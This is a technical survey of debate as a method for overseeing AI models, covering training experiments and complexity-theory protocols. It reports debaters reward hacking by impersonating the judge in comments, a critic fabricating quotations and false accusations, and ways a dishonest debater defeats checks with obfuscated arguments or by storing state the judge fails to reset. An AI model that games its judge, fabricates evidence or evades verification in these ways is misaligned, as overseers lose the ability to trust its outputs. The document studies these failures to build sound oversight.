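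| Source of Alice's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads her solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the debate | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers. More importantly, Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak with debate, whereas in the baseline it fell after peaking, even as her reward kept rising. A developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop baseline training.

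In the baseline, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, which the judge rewarded. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Alice did not develop this behaviour in debate, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The researchers do not fully understand why debate kept the judge's performance stable.

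They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The baseline now failed even faster, and one critique protected the judge less well. Letting Alice reply to Bob restored much of the protection, and she became nearly as accurate as she had been with the normal judge and no reply. A rebuttal can therefore help in training, at least when the judge is weak, even though Elasky and colleagues saw no benefit from rebuttals at run time.

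In another test, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training on the judge's verdicts overrode the instruction, and she ended up about as accurate as usual. This result is only mildly encouraging, because an instruction is easier to unlearn than a goal acquired during earlier training.

The evidence on whether the critic also needs training is mixed. Arcadia Alignment found little benefit from optimising it, whereas preliminary runs with an untrained critic in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* did no better than the baseline. The difference may be due to how strongly Alice was optimised. Choosing the best of 20 solutions may not be enough to defeat a fixed critic, while many training steps give her time to learn its weaknesses.

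Rewarding victory made Alice more accurate but did not make Bob honest. With the weakened judge, Bob routinely invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and he easily swayed the judge. When Alice could reply, she turned to capital letters and accusations. The same model plays both roles, so it practised fabricating objections while learning to solve the problems. Someone who only wants Alice's answers might accept this, but it is a more serious problem for someone who hopes that debate will train an honest model.

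In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a Qwen model and easier maths problems. They report that accuracy rose there too, while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms. Their judge became less reliable during training, whereas the Gemini judge remained stable.

That stability depended on a limit of between 50 and 150 words on Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, whether or not Alice was right, because the judge favoured longer critiques. The limit prevents this but also leaves Bob less room to explain a subtle mistake.

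## Verification as a constraint on the game

In the training experiments, Bob could win with long critiques and invented quotations because the judge was free to choose whichever side persuaded it. Theorists remove much of that freedom by modeling debates that narrow to a small question, which the judge can answer reliably and whose answer decides who wins. Under this verification constraint, a claim counts only if it passes a check. Theorists study how hard a problem such checks can settle.

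### The human as an oracle

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* models the human judge as an oracle, the computer science term for a black box that an algorithm can send questions to without seeing how it produces the answers. The oracle is a function O that takes a question of l bits, short enough for a person to read, and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no.

The task is a procedure M that consults O at some of its steps. To check a draft contract, for example, M might query O about whether each clause says what the client intended. The correct answer to the task is whatever M would output if people answered all its queries. Human answers are therefore the standard of correctness in this model, even where real people would be mistaken.

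Alice and Bob have access to the oracle only in that they can predict what people would say, and they can report those predictions dishonestly. When the judge queries the oracle, a real person answers, so a training debate requires one human answer for each query the judge makes. After training, a user needs no human answers and accepts Alice's output unless Bob objects.

In symbols, completeness and soundness require an honest debater's strategy to guarantee, for fixed probabilities c > 1/2 > s, that

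P(judge accepts) ≥ c if the claim is true, whatever Bob does

P(judge accepts) ≤ s if the claim is false, whatever Alice does

If nothing in the debate is random, c is 1 and s is 0. Otherwise the judge can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict. With c = 3/5 and s = 2/5, about 65 debates bring the chance of a wrong verdict down to 5%.

### From one answer to a full debate

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without debaters, this judge can answer the questions in the complexity class P.

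If Alice submits one answer x and nobody challenges her, the judge can settle any question in NP, the class of questions where every "yes" has a proof that H can check. One example is whether a school can timetable its classes without a clash. Finding a timetable may be extremely hard, but checking one is easy. If a good timetable exists, a sufficiently capable Alice will find it, and if none exists, nothing she submits will pass. The judge therefore accepts exactly when there is an x with H(q, x) = 1, which is the definition of NP.

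Whether White can force a win from some chess position is a different kind of question. Alice can name a good first move, but the reason it is good lies in White's answers to every possible reply. This is where Bob comes in. The possible debates form a tree in which Alice picks a branch, Bob picks a branch from there, and so on until they reach a leaf, which the judge checks. In the smallest case, each has one move with two options:

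| | Bob picks left | Bob picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice picks left | Alice wins | Bob wins |
| Alice picks right | Alice wins | Alice wins |

If Alice picks left, Bob picks right and wins. If she picks right, she wins whatever he does, so a capable Alice picks right. The judge looks at only one of the four leaves but still learns whether Alice has a move that beats every reply, which is a question about all four. In symbols, the debate decides whether ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. The same reasoning applies to a tree of any depth if we work backwards from the leaves. With 100 alternating moves and two options each, the judge still checks only one of about 10³⁰ leaves.

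If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate settles exactly the questions in PSPACE. These are the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer can work out who wins by exploring the tree of possible moves one branch at a time, reusing the same memory for each.

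To see why debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, consider a computer with m bits of memory. Its memory has at most 2ᵐ possible states, so the computer must finish within about 2ᵐ steps or repeat itself forever. Alice claims that the computation ends in "yes" and states what the memory contains at the halfway point. If her claim is false, at least one half of her account must be false, and Bob picks that half. Alice then states the memory's contents at the midpoint of that half, and Bob picks again. After about m rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. If Alice's claim is true and she answers honestly, Bob can't find a false step, because both halves of a true account are true.

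Irving and colleagues illustrate the halving with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She must split her count between the two halves of the range, and she claims four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The second count is false, so Bob disputes it. She then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the count for 12 to 15. She claims one prime from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. Bob disputes the count for 14 to 15, and she has to say that 15 is prime. The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5. Because each round halves the range, 16 numbers take four rounds, a million take 20, and all the numbers of up to 300 bits take 300.

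No real debaters could carry out that last debate. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2¹⁵⁰ steps for numbers of that size, so an honest Alice couldn't work out the right totals and an honest Bob couldn't tell which half was wrong. Their theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which is why they call the complexity results analogies. The theorem shows that a weak judge needn't be what limits debate, but it doesn't show that a real debater could play the honest strategy, or that honesty would still win if both sides had limited computing power.

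### Alice writes everything down

Doubly-efficient debate replaces unlimited debaters with an honest side that has a realistic amount of work to do. The name means that both the honest debater and the judge must be efficient. The liar may still have unlimited computing power. The task is a procedure M of T steps, and the debate goes as follows:

1. Alice writes out the result of every step of M, including her prediction of each human answer.
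2. Bob either accepts or names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks that step. If it is a routine calculation, the judge applies the rule. If it is a human judgement, a person answers the question. Alice wins if the step is right.

If Alice's final output is wrong, Bob can find a mistake by running M himself and comparing transcripts. At the first entry where hers differs from his, her inputs are right and her result is wrong, so the step fails the judge's check. If her transcript is correct, every step passes. A liar's extra computing power doesn't help, because it can't make a wrong step pass. Because the judge examines the step itself and not Bob's description of it, an invented objection also fails, unlike in the training experiments.

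For a task that takes T steps, the honest debaters need time on the order of T log T, little more than the task itself. The number of human answers is constant, however long the task is. A halving protocol also works with efficient debaters, but the judge has to read a snapshot of the whole memory in each round. For a million steps and 10,000 bits of memory, the judge reads about 20 snapshots, or 200,000 bits.

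However, the protocol covers a narrower class of problems, because the whole computation must be short enough for Alice to write out and people must be able to judge each step. It covers work that a person with enough time could check by reading all of it, such as a long contract. It can also cover a plan that Alice devised herself, as long as she supplies an argument for it that people could check step by step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* acknowledges that very capable systems may do work for which no such argument of feasible length exists.

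### Questioning independent copies

A judge who reads only a few entries needs to know that Alice can't change them. A complete written transcript guarantees this, but Alice could cheat if she supplied entries on request. Suppose step 700 uses the result of step 300. If Bob disputes step 700, Alice could report a false result for step 300 that makes step 700 look right, even though she would have reported the true result if he had disputed step 300.

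Cross-examination prevents this by questioning separate copies of Alice that can't communicate. A copy asked for the result of step 300 isn't told which step is in dispute, so it can't tailor its reply. The copies can agree reliably only by keeping to one fixed account, and a fixed account with a wrong ending must contain a wrong step. With language models, a developer can easily arrange this by running the same model several times or by deleting the earlier messages before asking the next question.

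In 2020, Barnes and Christiano introduced cross-examination, which lets a debater question copies of its opponent. For debaters with unlimited computing power, it extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long. Nobody could write down such a proof, but copies of a debater can each answer questions about small parts of it.

### When people give different answers

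Two lawyers may disagree about whether a clause is clear. To allow for this, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* also considers an oracle that answers yes with some probability, such as the share of people who would say yes. Alice now has to state probabilities, and small errors in them can add up over a long task.

The protocol therefore needs M to be stable. M is K-Lipschitz at the oracle O if, for every other oracle O′ and every input x,

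|P(M outputs 1 with O) − P(M outputs 1 with O′)| < K · max over z of |P(O(z) = 1) − P(O′(z) = 1)|

If the probability of each human answer changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the result changes by less than K times that amount.

Suppose 100 people are each certain to answer no to a question, and then each person's chance of answering yes rises to 1%. If M picks one person at random and reports their answer, its chance of outputting yes also rises from 0 to 1%, so K is about 1. If M instead outputs yes when an odd number of people say yes, its chance rises from 0 to 43%. For smaller changes, the increase is close to 100 times the change in each person's chance, so K is about 100.

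At each step, Alice states the probability p̂ that the result is 1. To draw the result, a copy of Alice and a copy of Bob each choose a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The draw is the fractional part of their sum, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The result is 1 if the draw is at most p̂. The draw is fair as long as one debater is honest, because the fractional part is random if either number is truly random.

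Bob can stop the debate at any step where he thinks p̂ is wrong. The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and says three people in four would find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to human raters. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters, and otherwise Bob wins.

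The protocol has a completeness of 3/5 and a soundness of 2/5. The honest debaters need time on the order of K²T log T, and people give on the order of K² answers. For a fixed K, the human effort doesn't grow with the length of the task. But K can be as large as the number of steps, T, and once it exceeds √T, asking people about every step may require fewer human answers than the debate.

The constant is also very large. The printed protocol has the judge collect 192d² ln 100 answers to the disputed question, where d = 150K. For K = 1 this is about 20 million answers, enough to test whether Alice's figure is within 1/600 of the truth. The computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a looser margin would need far fewer answers, but estimating a share to within one percentage point still takes about 10,000. Nobody could run the protocol as written with human raters,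 although the result is encouraging about how the judge's workload grows.

### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, whose circuit theorem lets Bob point to a single faulty gate, instead measure the judge's effort by the total number of bits the judge reads from the question and the transcript. They call the smallest sufficient number the debate query complexity.

A counting argument gives a lower limit on how many bits the judge must read. If the judge reads k bits, choosing each based on those already read, its possible choices cover fewer than 2ᵏ different bits. When the answer depends on all n bits of the question, those choices must cover every bit, so k must be at least log₂ n. Letting the judge choose bits at random and be wrong a third of the time lowers this limit by at most 3 bits.

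The upper limit comes from applying the circuit theorem to the judge's work. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out the computation the judge would have done on the transcript, so the judge reads only log₂ m + 3 bits, where m is the number of gates in that computation. Since a PSPACE debate needs only a polynomial-time judge, the number of bits is proportional to log n. The converse also holds, so the problems that debate can decide with a logarithmic number of bits read are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with a polynomial-length advice string that is the same for all questions of a given length.

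For a million-bit question in which every bit matters, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the judge must read at least around 20 bits, however complex the problem. If the judge's original computation had 10¹² gates, the judge would need to read at most 43 bits. Both numbers are tiny compared with a million, and proving that debate needs much more would be difficult. A proof that some problem in NP with n-bit inputs requires log₂ n + 6 bits would also show that its circuits need at least 8n gates, and the best such bound they cite is about 5n.

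However, these bits are a poor measure of how much time a human judge would need. Most of them identify the disputed gate, and the theorem assumes that the judge can check any gate immediately. The theorem also concerns fixed mathematical functions that don't involve human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions to people would change the count, and whether the result holds when debaters have limited computing power.

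### Checking a single prover

Debate uses two debaters, but a classical theorem suggests that one might be enough. In 1992 Shamir proved that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true PSPACE claim, and has almost no chance of convincing it of a false one. The verifier asks random questions and checks that the answers are consistent with each other. The theorem is known as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proof.

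Shamir's proof rewrites every step of the computation as algebra, which is impossible if some steps are human judgements that nobody can see inside. A result relativises if it still holds when the computation can consult any oracle. The debate theorem of Irving and colleagues relativises, but Shamir's theorem does not. The UK AISI alignment team thinks an interactive proof must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

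If Alice hides one bad clause in a contract with 1,000 clauses, the whole contract is unsound. A judge who asks people about 50 clauses at random has a 5% chance of finding it, and Alice's own answers don't help the judge. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no efficient single-prover protocol can verify every computation with an oracle.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) avoids this problem by requiring the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. To defend a false output, Alice then has to give false answers to more than that fraction of the questions, and random checks will soon find one. With ε = 0.1, 20 checks miss every false answer about 12% of the time, and 44 checks do so less than 1% of the time.

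Alice must not be able to change her answers once she knows which ones the judge will check. In the cryptographic version, she first sends a short fingerprint of her full list of questions and answers, computed so that she can't feasibly find another list that matches it. She then gives a short cryptographic proof that the list leads to her output. The judge picks entries at random, Alice reveals them, and people answer those questions. This requires on the order of 1/ε human answers. A version without cryptography works even if Alice has unlimited computing power, but it takes more rounds and more work from the judge.

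Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on one answer is of little use. Li and colleagues use a more flexible condition of the same kind in their debates over sub-claims. But some important tasks aren't robust. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives the example of misplaced commas in laws and contracts that cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

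Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority. This makes the answers more reliable, but it doesn't make the contract robust in their sense. With 1,000 clauses and 100 people per clause, there are 100,000 answers, and changing about 50 of them is enough to reverse the majority on one clause and therefore the verdict. So ε is below 1/2,000, and the judge would need thousands of random checks, more than the 1,000 needed to ask one person about every clause.

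The other protocol needs only one query and does not require robustness, but its oracle must be a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so if Alice's answers are wrong anywhere, a single check at a random point will almost certainly reveal the error. A designer can convert a database into this form, but there is no comparable way to convert human judgement.

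### Rewinding the prover

Unlike the provers of classical theory, an AI model may run on a machine that the judge controls. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use this control instead of the cryptographic fingerprint. The judge saves the model's state once the model has settled on its list of answers. To check entries, the judge restores that state before asking for each one, so the model never learns what else the judge has asked and can't adapt one answer to another. This is similar to cross-examination, but it restarts one model repeatedly instead of using separate copies.

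The number of human answers is again on the order of 1/ε. The guarantee holds against provers with unlimited computing power, but it fails if the model can store information somewhere that the judge doesn't reset. An AI agent that can write to files or send messages would have to be prevented from doing so during the check.

Guan and colleagues measured how much work verification takes, using handwritten digits. Their oracle was a classifier that receives six pixels at a time, modelled on the judge in the 2018 experiment. The computation queried the classifier on as many as 67 million random views of an image and determined whether most of them supported a given digit. The judge needed a median of between 74 and 80 queries to verify the result, whether there were 256 views or 67 million. The chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. For the largest computations, the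 judge took about an eighth of the time needed to run the computation, while the prover took about 60 times as long as running it.

The experiment demonstrates the protocol's efficiency but provides little evidence about realistic oversight. Guan and colleagues chose images for which the majority was clear, and they point out that the judge could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about 80 views. The protocol becomes useful when later questions depend on earlier answers or when the answers need further processing, and the experiment included neither case. Guan and colleagues also assumed that saving and restoring the prover required no resources, which would not be true for a large model.

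### A person who does the checking

In the protocols above, an algorithm runs the check and people only answer its questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* makes the person the verifier and allows her to make mistakes. To decide whether to accept a claim, she repeatedly picks something to check, and the model supplies the details. Each passed check adds evidence, and she accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance. She rejects it if a check fails or if she runs out of rounds. The paper assumes limits on how often a false claim can pass a check and how often she carries out a check wrongly. Under these assumptions, it bounds the chance that she ever accepts a false claim, whatever the model says.

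One of its examples is a conference schedule that is supposed to have no conflicts. If the schedule has 20 requirements and violates one, a random check finds the violation one time in 20. The organiser would need 59 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding it, so she would do better to check all 20 requirements. Random checks work much better for a claim that two matrices multiply to give a third. Multiplying both sides by a random vector exposes a wrong product at least half the time, so five checks leave at most about a 3% chance of missing it.

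More checks give a correct claim more chances to fail. If a person handles each check correctly 98% of the time, a correct product passes five checks at least 90% of the time, but a correct schedule is guaranteed to pass 59 checks only about 30% of the time. The method therefore depends on finding checks that are easy for a person and likely to expose an error. Many open-ended tasks have no obvious check of this kind.

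Another line of work trains the verifier instead of specifying it. Anil and colleagues introduced prover–verifier games in 2021, and Hammond and Adam-Day later developed neural interactive proofs. Both groups studied when the equilibria of a game between a prover and a verifier correspond to valid proof systems. Kirchner and colleagues' theorem about perfect completeness and soundness is part of this work. If training doesn't reach the equilibrium, the verifier may still have weaknesses that a prover can exploit. A fixed protocol avoids that problem but requires knowing in advance how to check the task.

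### What a second debater adds and costs

The table compares the protocols in which an algorithm runs the check. The numbers of human answers leave out constant factors.

| Protocol | Human answers | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate, fixed answers | Constant | Bob finds a wrong step and reports it |
| Doubly-efficient debate, varying answers | K² | The same, and K is small |
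| Chen and colleagues, cryptographic version | 1/ε | The task is robust, and Alice can't break the cryptography |
| Guan and colleagues | 1/ε | The task is robust, and the judge can fully reset Alice |

Bob searches for the mistake. In the contract with one bad clause, he reads all 1,000 clauses, and the judge asks a person about only one. Without him, the judge has to search at random, which works only if a false output requires many false answers. A second debater is therefore most valuable for tasks that a single mistake can ruin.

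The developer has to trust Bob to expose Alice's errors. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two models of equal ability, properly motivated, one of which is truthful. Their objection about ability is weaker for doubly-efficient debate, where an honest Bob who can carry out the task himself can defeat a far more powerful liar. Their objection about truthfulness is harder to answer because, although the payoffs give Bob a reason to expose Alice, he may have learned to stay silent, or he may share her blind spot if both are copies of one model. After training, when no human checks the debates, Bob's silence is the only sign the user has that Alice's answer is right.

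A developer could guard against this by having human raters check some of the steps Bob accepts. If 300 of these steps, chosen at random, are all correct, the developer can be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of accepted steps are wrong. That would rule out a Bob who lets most errors through in work that is full of them, but not one who keeps quiet about a single flawed clause in a thousand.

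## Debaters with limited computing power

Doubly-efficient debate guarantees that Bob can find a mistake, because Alice writes out every step in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) covers the case where that written version would be too long to produce. A model may reach an answer quickly using shortcuts it learned in training, but the same argument takes far more steps if a person has to be able to judge each one. Suppose the model takes 1,000 steps, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person could judge. Writing everything out takes a million steps. If Alice writes out only her own 1,000 steps, Bob disputes one, and Alice expands just that one, the debate takes 2,000 steps.

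Researchers call this recursive debate, and the halving protocol of Irving and colleagues is an example. It saves an enormous amount of work, but only if Bob knows which step to dispute.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes a kind of argument that defeats Bob at exactly this point. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that factors exist, but the test doesn't reveal them.

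A dishonest Alice can still argue that there are no prime factors in the range. She picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false. But if Bob could reliably tell which, he could factor the number, and no published method does that in a feasible time. So he guesses, and Alice splits the range he picked in two again. Eventually they reach a range small enough for the judge to check. It almost certainly contains no factor, so Alice wins.

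Questioning Alice more cleverly doesn't help, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either. An argument like this, with so many steps that nobody can feasibly find the flawed one, is called an obfuscated argument.

Barnes and Christiano also give a method from formal logic that works for any false claim F. Alice finds a statement A that, as far as anyone can tell, is as likely to be true as false. She then claims "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because logic counts an if–then statement with a false premise as true. Exactly one of the two claims is therefore false, and Bob can't tell which without working out whether A is true. Alice can split each claim again, using a new statement of this kind each time, so that a true claim yields two true ones and a false claim yields one true and one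 false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of them false, and Bob has no reason to suspect any one more than the others.

### How the problem appeared in human debates

Barnes and Christiano came across obfuscated arguments while testing debates between people about physics problems. They chose judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easier physics question wrong, so that the problems would be hard for them.

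The researchers kept finding tricks that helped dishonest debaters and changing the rules to stop them. They required explicit claims and objections when debaters dodged questions, and added cross-examination when debaters used a word in two senses. None of these changes stopped obfuscated arguments. As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they had been studying.

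The method resembles the recipe from logic. The dishonest debater looks for a sub-claim that an honest debater might plausibly make, that would support the wrong answer, and that has about an even chance of being true given that the answer is wrong. After making many such claims, the debater has probably introduced several useful false assumptions but doesn't know which claims are false.

In the factoring example, a judge might be able to recognise such arguments by their length and by how many steps they depend on, since the honest side can explain that primality tests are easy to verify and factors are hard to find. In physics, however, the honest arguments looked much the same. An expert often trusts an answer because of an instinct developed over hundreds of problems, and has to replace that instinct with many small steps to convince a layperson. Two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano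 mapped out each had about 30 claims with less than half filled in. To side with the honest debater at the end of a branch, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

The judge therefore finds it very hard to tell an honest argument from an obfuscated one. In both cases, one debater defends a long argument and the other says that it must contain a mistake somewhere. Every step the judge checks is correct if the argument is honest, and almost every step is correct if it is obfuscated.

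This evidence shows that skilled people can build such arguments, but it doesn't show how common they would be in debates between AI systems. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. In a comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a reader raised the optimistic possibility that the chance of error can be spread over many steps only for certain kinds of question, and that people could learn to recognise them.

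### What is left of the guarantees

With unlimited computing power, Bob would factor the number and pick the right range. With limited power, a Bob who guesses at each of ten splits finds the single false claim in one of every 1,024 debates on average. Alice then wins 99.9% of the time if she lies and 100% if she is honest. Honesty is still the better strategy, but the difference is so small that it would hardly affect training.

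The results for PSPACE and NEXP both assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano write that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class in which each true claim has a short proof that a fast checker can verify with the help of random choices. In that case, the debaters might as well write out their whole arguments and let a model trained to imitate a human look for flaws.

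They concluded that a judge can trust an argument in two cases. The argument may be small enough that a random search would find a single flaw, or it may be robust, meaning that its conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are wrong. They believed that many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way to rescue the remaining arguments by letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the questions her argument relies on. In the factoring example, Bob multiplies two primes and asks a fresh copy of Alice, who doesn't know them, whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If she confidently denies it and he can produce such a factor, he has shown that her denials are unreliable. But Bob must be able to make up a problem that looks like the real one and whose answer he knows. The post gives a cryptographic puzzle for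 which this is infeasible, and it leaves open which problems allow it.

### Prover–estimator debate

In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob is the estimator. He only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true, instead of searching for the flaw himself. Alice, the prover, has to find a place where his probabilities are wrong.

Let d be the number of levels in the argument, ρ a limit on how sensitive it may be, and r = 1/ρ. The debate goes as follows:

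1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob states a probability p̂ that the correct answer is yes. A random draw comes up yes with that probability. Alice earns r^(d+1) if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's p̂ for the current claim is too low (s = 1), about right (s = 0) or too high (s = −1).
3. Alice breaks the claim into q sub-claims. A fixed rule determines whether the claim is true from which of them are true.
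4. Bob states a joint probability distribution over the sub-claims. This lets him say, for example, that exactly one is false and that he doesn't know which.
5. A random draw from Bob's distribution marks each sub-claim true or false, and the rule turns the marks into a result m of 1 or 0. With k levels left, Alice earns r^k · s · (m − p̂).
6. Alice picks one sub-claim to continue with. Bob's probability for it becomes the new p̂, and the debaters return to step 2.
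7. At the bottom, a person judges the remaining claim. Alice earns s · (judgement − p̂), where the judgement is 1 or 0.

Bob's payoff is the negative of Alice's. The payment in step 5 tests whether Bob's probabilities are consistent from one level to the next, and the payment in step 7 tests them against human judgement.

Suppose Alice has hidden one false sub-claim among ten and nobody knows which one it is. Bob says that exactly one is false, with a 10% chance for each. This fits his view that the main claim is false, so Alice gains nothing from the consistency check. If she then picks a sub-claim and says that Bob's 90% probability of it being true is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, for an average of zero. Obfuscation no longer helps Alice, because she can't find the flaw any better than Bob can.

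### Why the argument has to be stable

Bob could use the same trick against an honest Alice by spreading a little doubt over many true sub-claims. Suppose Alice correctly says that most of 99 published papers support a claim, in an argument with a single level and ρ = 4. Bob falsely gives her statement a 20% chance of being true. He can then either give accurate probabilities for the papers or keep lying, with just enough doubt about each paper to make a majority 20% likely. The table shows Alice's expected payoff.

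| Papers that support the claim | Bob is honest throughout | Bob lies, then switches | Bob lies throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 | 0.063 | 0.213 | 0.219 |
| 50 of 99 | 0.063 | 0.213 | 0.029 |

With 66 papers in favour, 17 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so Bob has to give each of the 66 about a 21% chance of being wrong. Alice picks any of them, a person confirms that it is right, and she gains the difference. With 50 in favour, one wrong paper is enough, so Bob only has to give each a 1.6% chance of being wrong. Alice then has almost nothing to gain, and Bob benefits from lying.

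Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule out the second case with a condition they call ρ-stability. It requires that whenever random errors make each sub-claim's truth value wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related to each other. The first version of the paper, from 2025, defined stability through conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, and joined as authors for the July 2026 version.

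The payments also have to grow from level to level. Each level's payments are ρ times those of the level before, so at whatever level Bob's story breaks down, Alice gains more than she lost to his earlier lies.

### What the guarantee promises

If Alice knows the answer to every sub-claim and her argument is stable, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob, however powerful. In the other direction, for every Alice there is a Bob of limited size who holds her average payoff to at most

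P(Alice's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is an error that shrinks as Bob gets larger. This second guarantee doesn't require stability. An unstable argument can therefore make the protocol less useful, but a best-responding Bob can still keep a liar from profiting.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues combine the two guarantees into a theorem about Stackelberg equilibria in which Alice leads. In every such equilibrium, even an approximate one, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, which is more than 95% for ε = 1%. The theorem's conditions are demanding. With ρ = 4 and three levels, arguments must be stable on all but about one question in 25,600, and Alice must know all the sub-claims on all but the same share.

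This is an average over questions. It doesn't identify which questions make up the remaining 5%, and a wrong answer to a particular question won't necessarily lose. The payoff from a single debate is only loosely related to whether Alice was right.

The Bob in the theorem is also tailored to one particular Alice. The proof starts with a Bob who considers all possibilities equally likely. It adjusts his probabilities whenever a test that uses Alice's abilities could distinguish them from the truth. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test remains, so Alice can't detect Bob's remaining errors or profit from them. But each adjustment uses the true answers, so nobody could carry out this procedure, and the proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists.

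He may also be large. With q sub-claims, his size grows in proportion to q · 2^(3q), because he has to handle every combination of true and false sub-claims. The exponential factor is 512 for three sub-claims, about a billion for ten, and about 10^89 for the 99 papers. In practice, Alice would have to break her arguments into a few sub-claims at a time.

For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he is always close to his best reply. They point out that a developer could then tell from Alice's average payoff whether training had worked, since that payoff reaches 1/ρ^(d+1) only if she is nearly always right. But if Bob hasn't found his best reply, Alice could get the same payoff by lying. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train the two roles with small Llama models, and neither side learned reliably.

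### Sampling a sub-claim instead of estimating

The later protocol of Li and colleagues handles the same class of stable arguments but drops the probabilities. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks a sub-claim at random:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She breaks her claim into q sub-claims and labels each one true or false. If the labels don't imply her answer, she loses.
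3. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to changes in the labels. If the sensitivity is above the limit ρ, she loses.
4. Otherwise Bob draws a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice has to defend her label for it in the same way.
5. After d levels, a person judges the one remaining sub-claim. Alice wins if her label is right.

The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity (FBS), which comes from the study of how many inputs an algorithm has to read. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims whose labels, if all reversed together, would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ and solves the following linear program, a problem of minimising a sum under linear constraints:

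minimise t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q

subject to tᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, and the sum of tᵢ over B ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B

The smallest possible total is the fractional block sensitivity. This is the dual form of the program, and the original form, which puts weights on the blocks instead, gives the same value. An argument is ρ-stable exactly when this minimum is at most ρ. In step 4, Bob draws sub-claim i with probability tᵢ divided by the total.

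If a majority vote among 99 papers decides the answer and Alice says 66 of them support the claim, any 17 of those 66 form a sensitive block. By symmetry, the best solution gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and the others 0, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. The table shows how this total changes with the size of the majority.

| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Fewest that must be wrong if the claim is false | Fractional block sensitivity | Chance that Bob draws a wrong one |
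|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | at least 11% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | at least 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | at least 39% |

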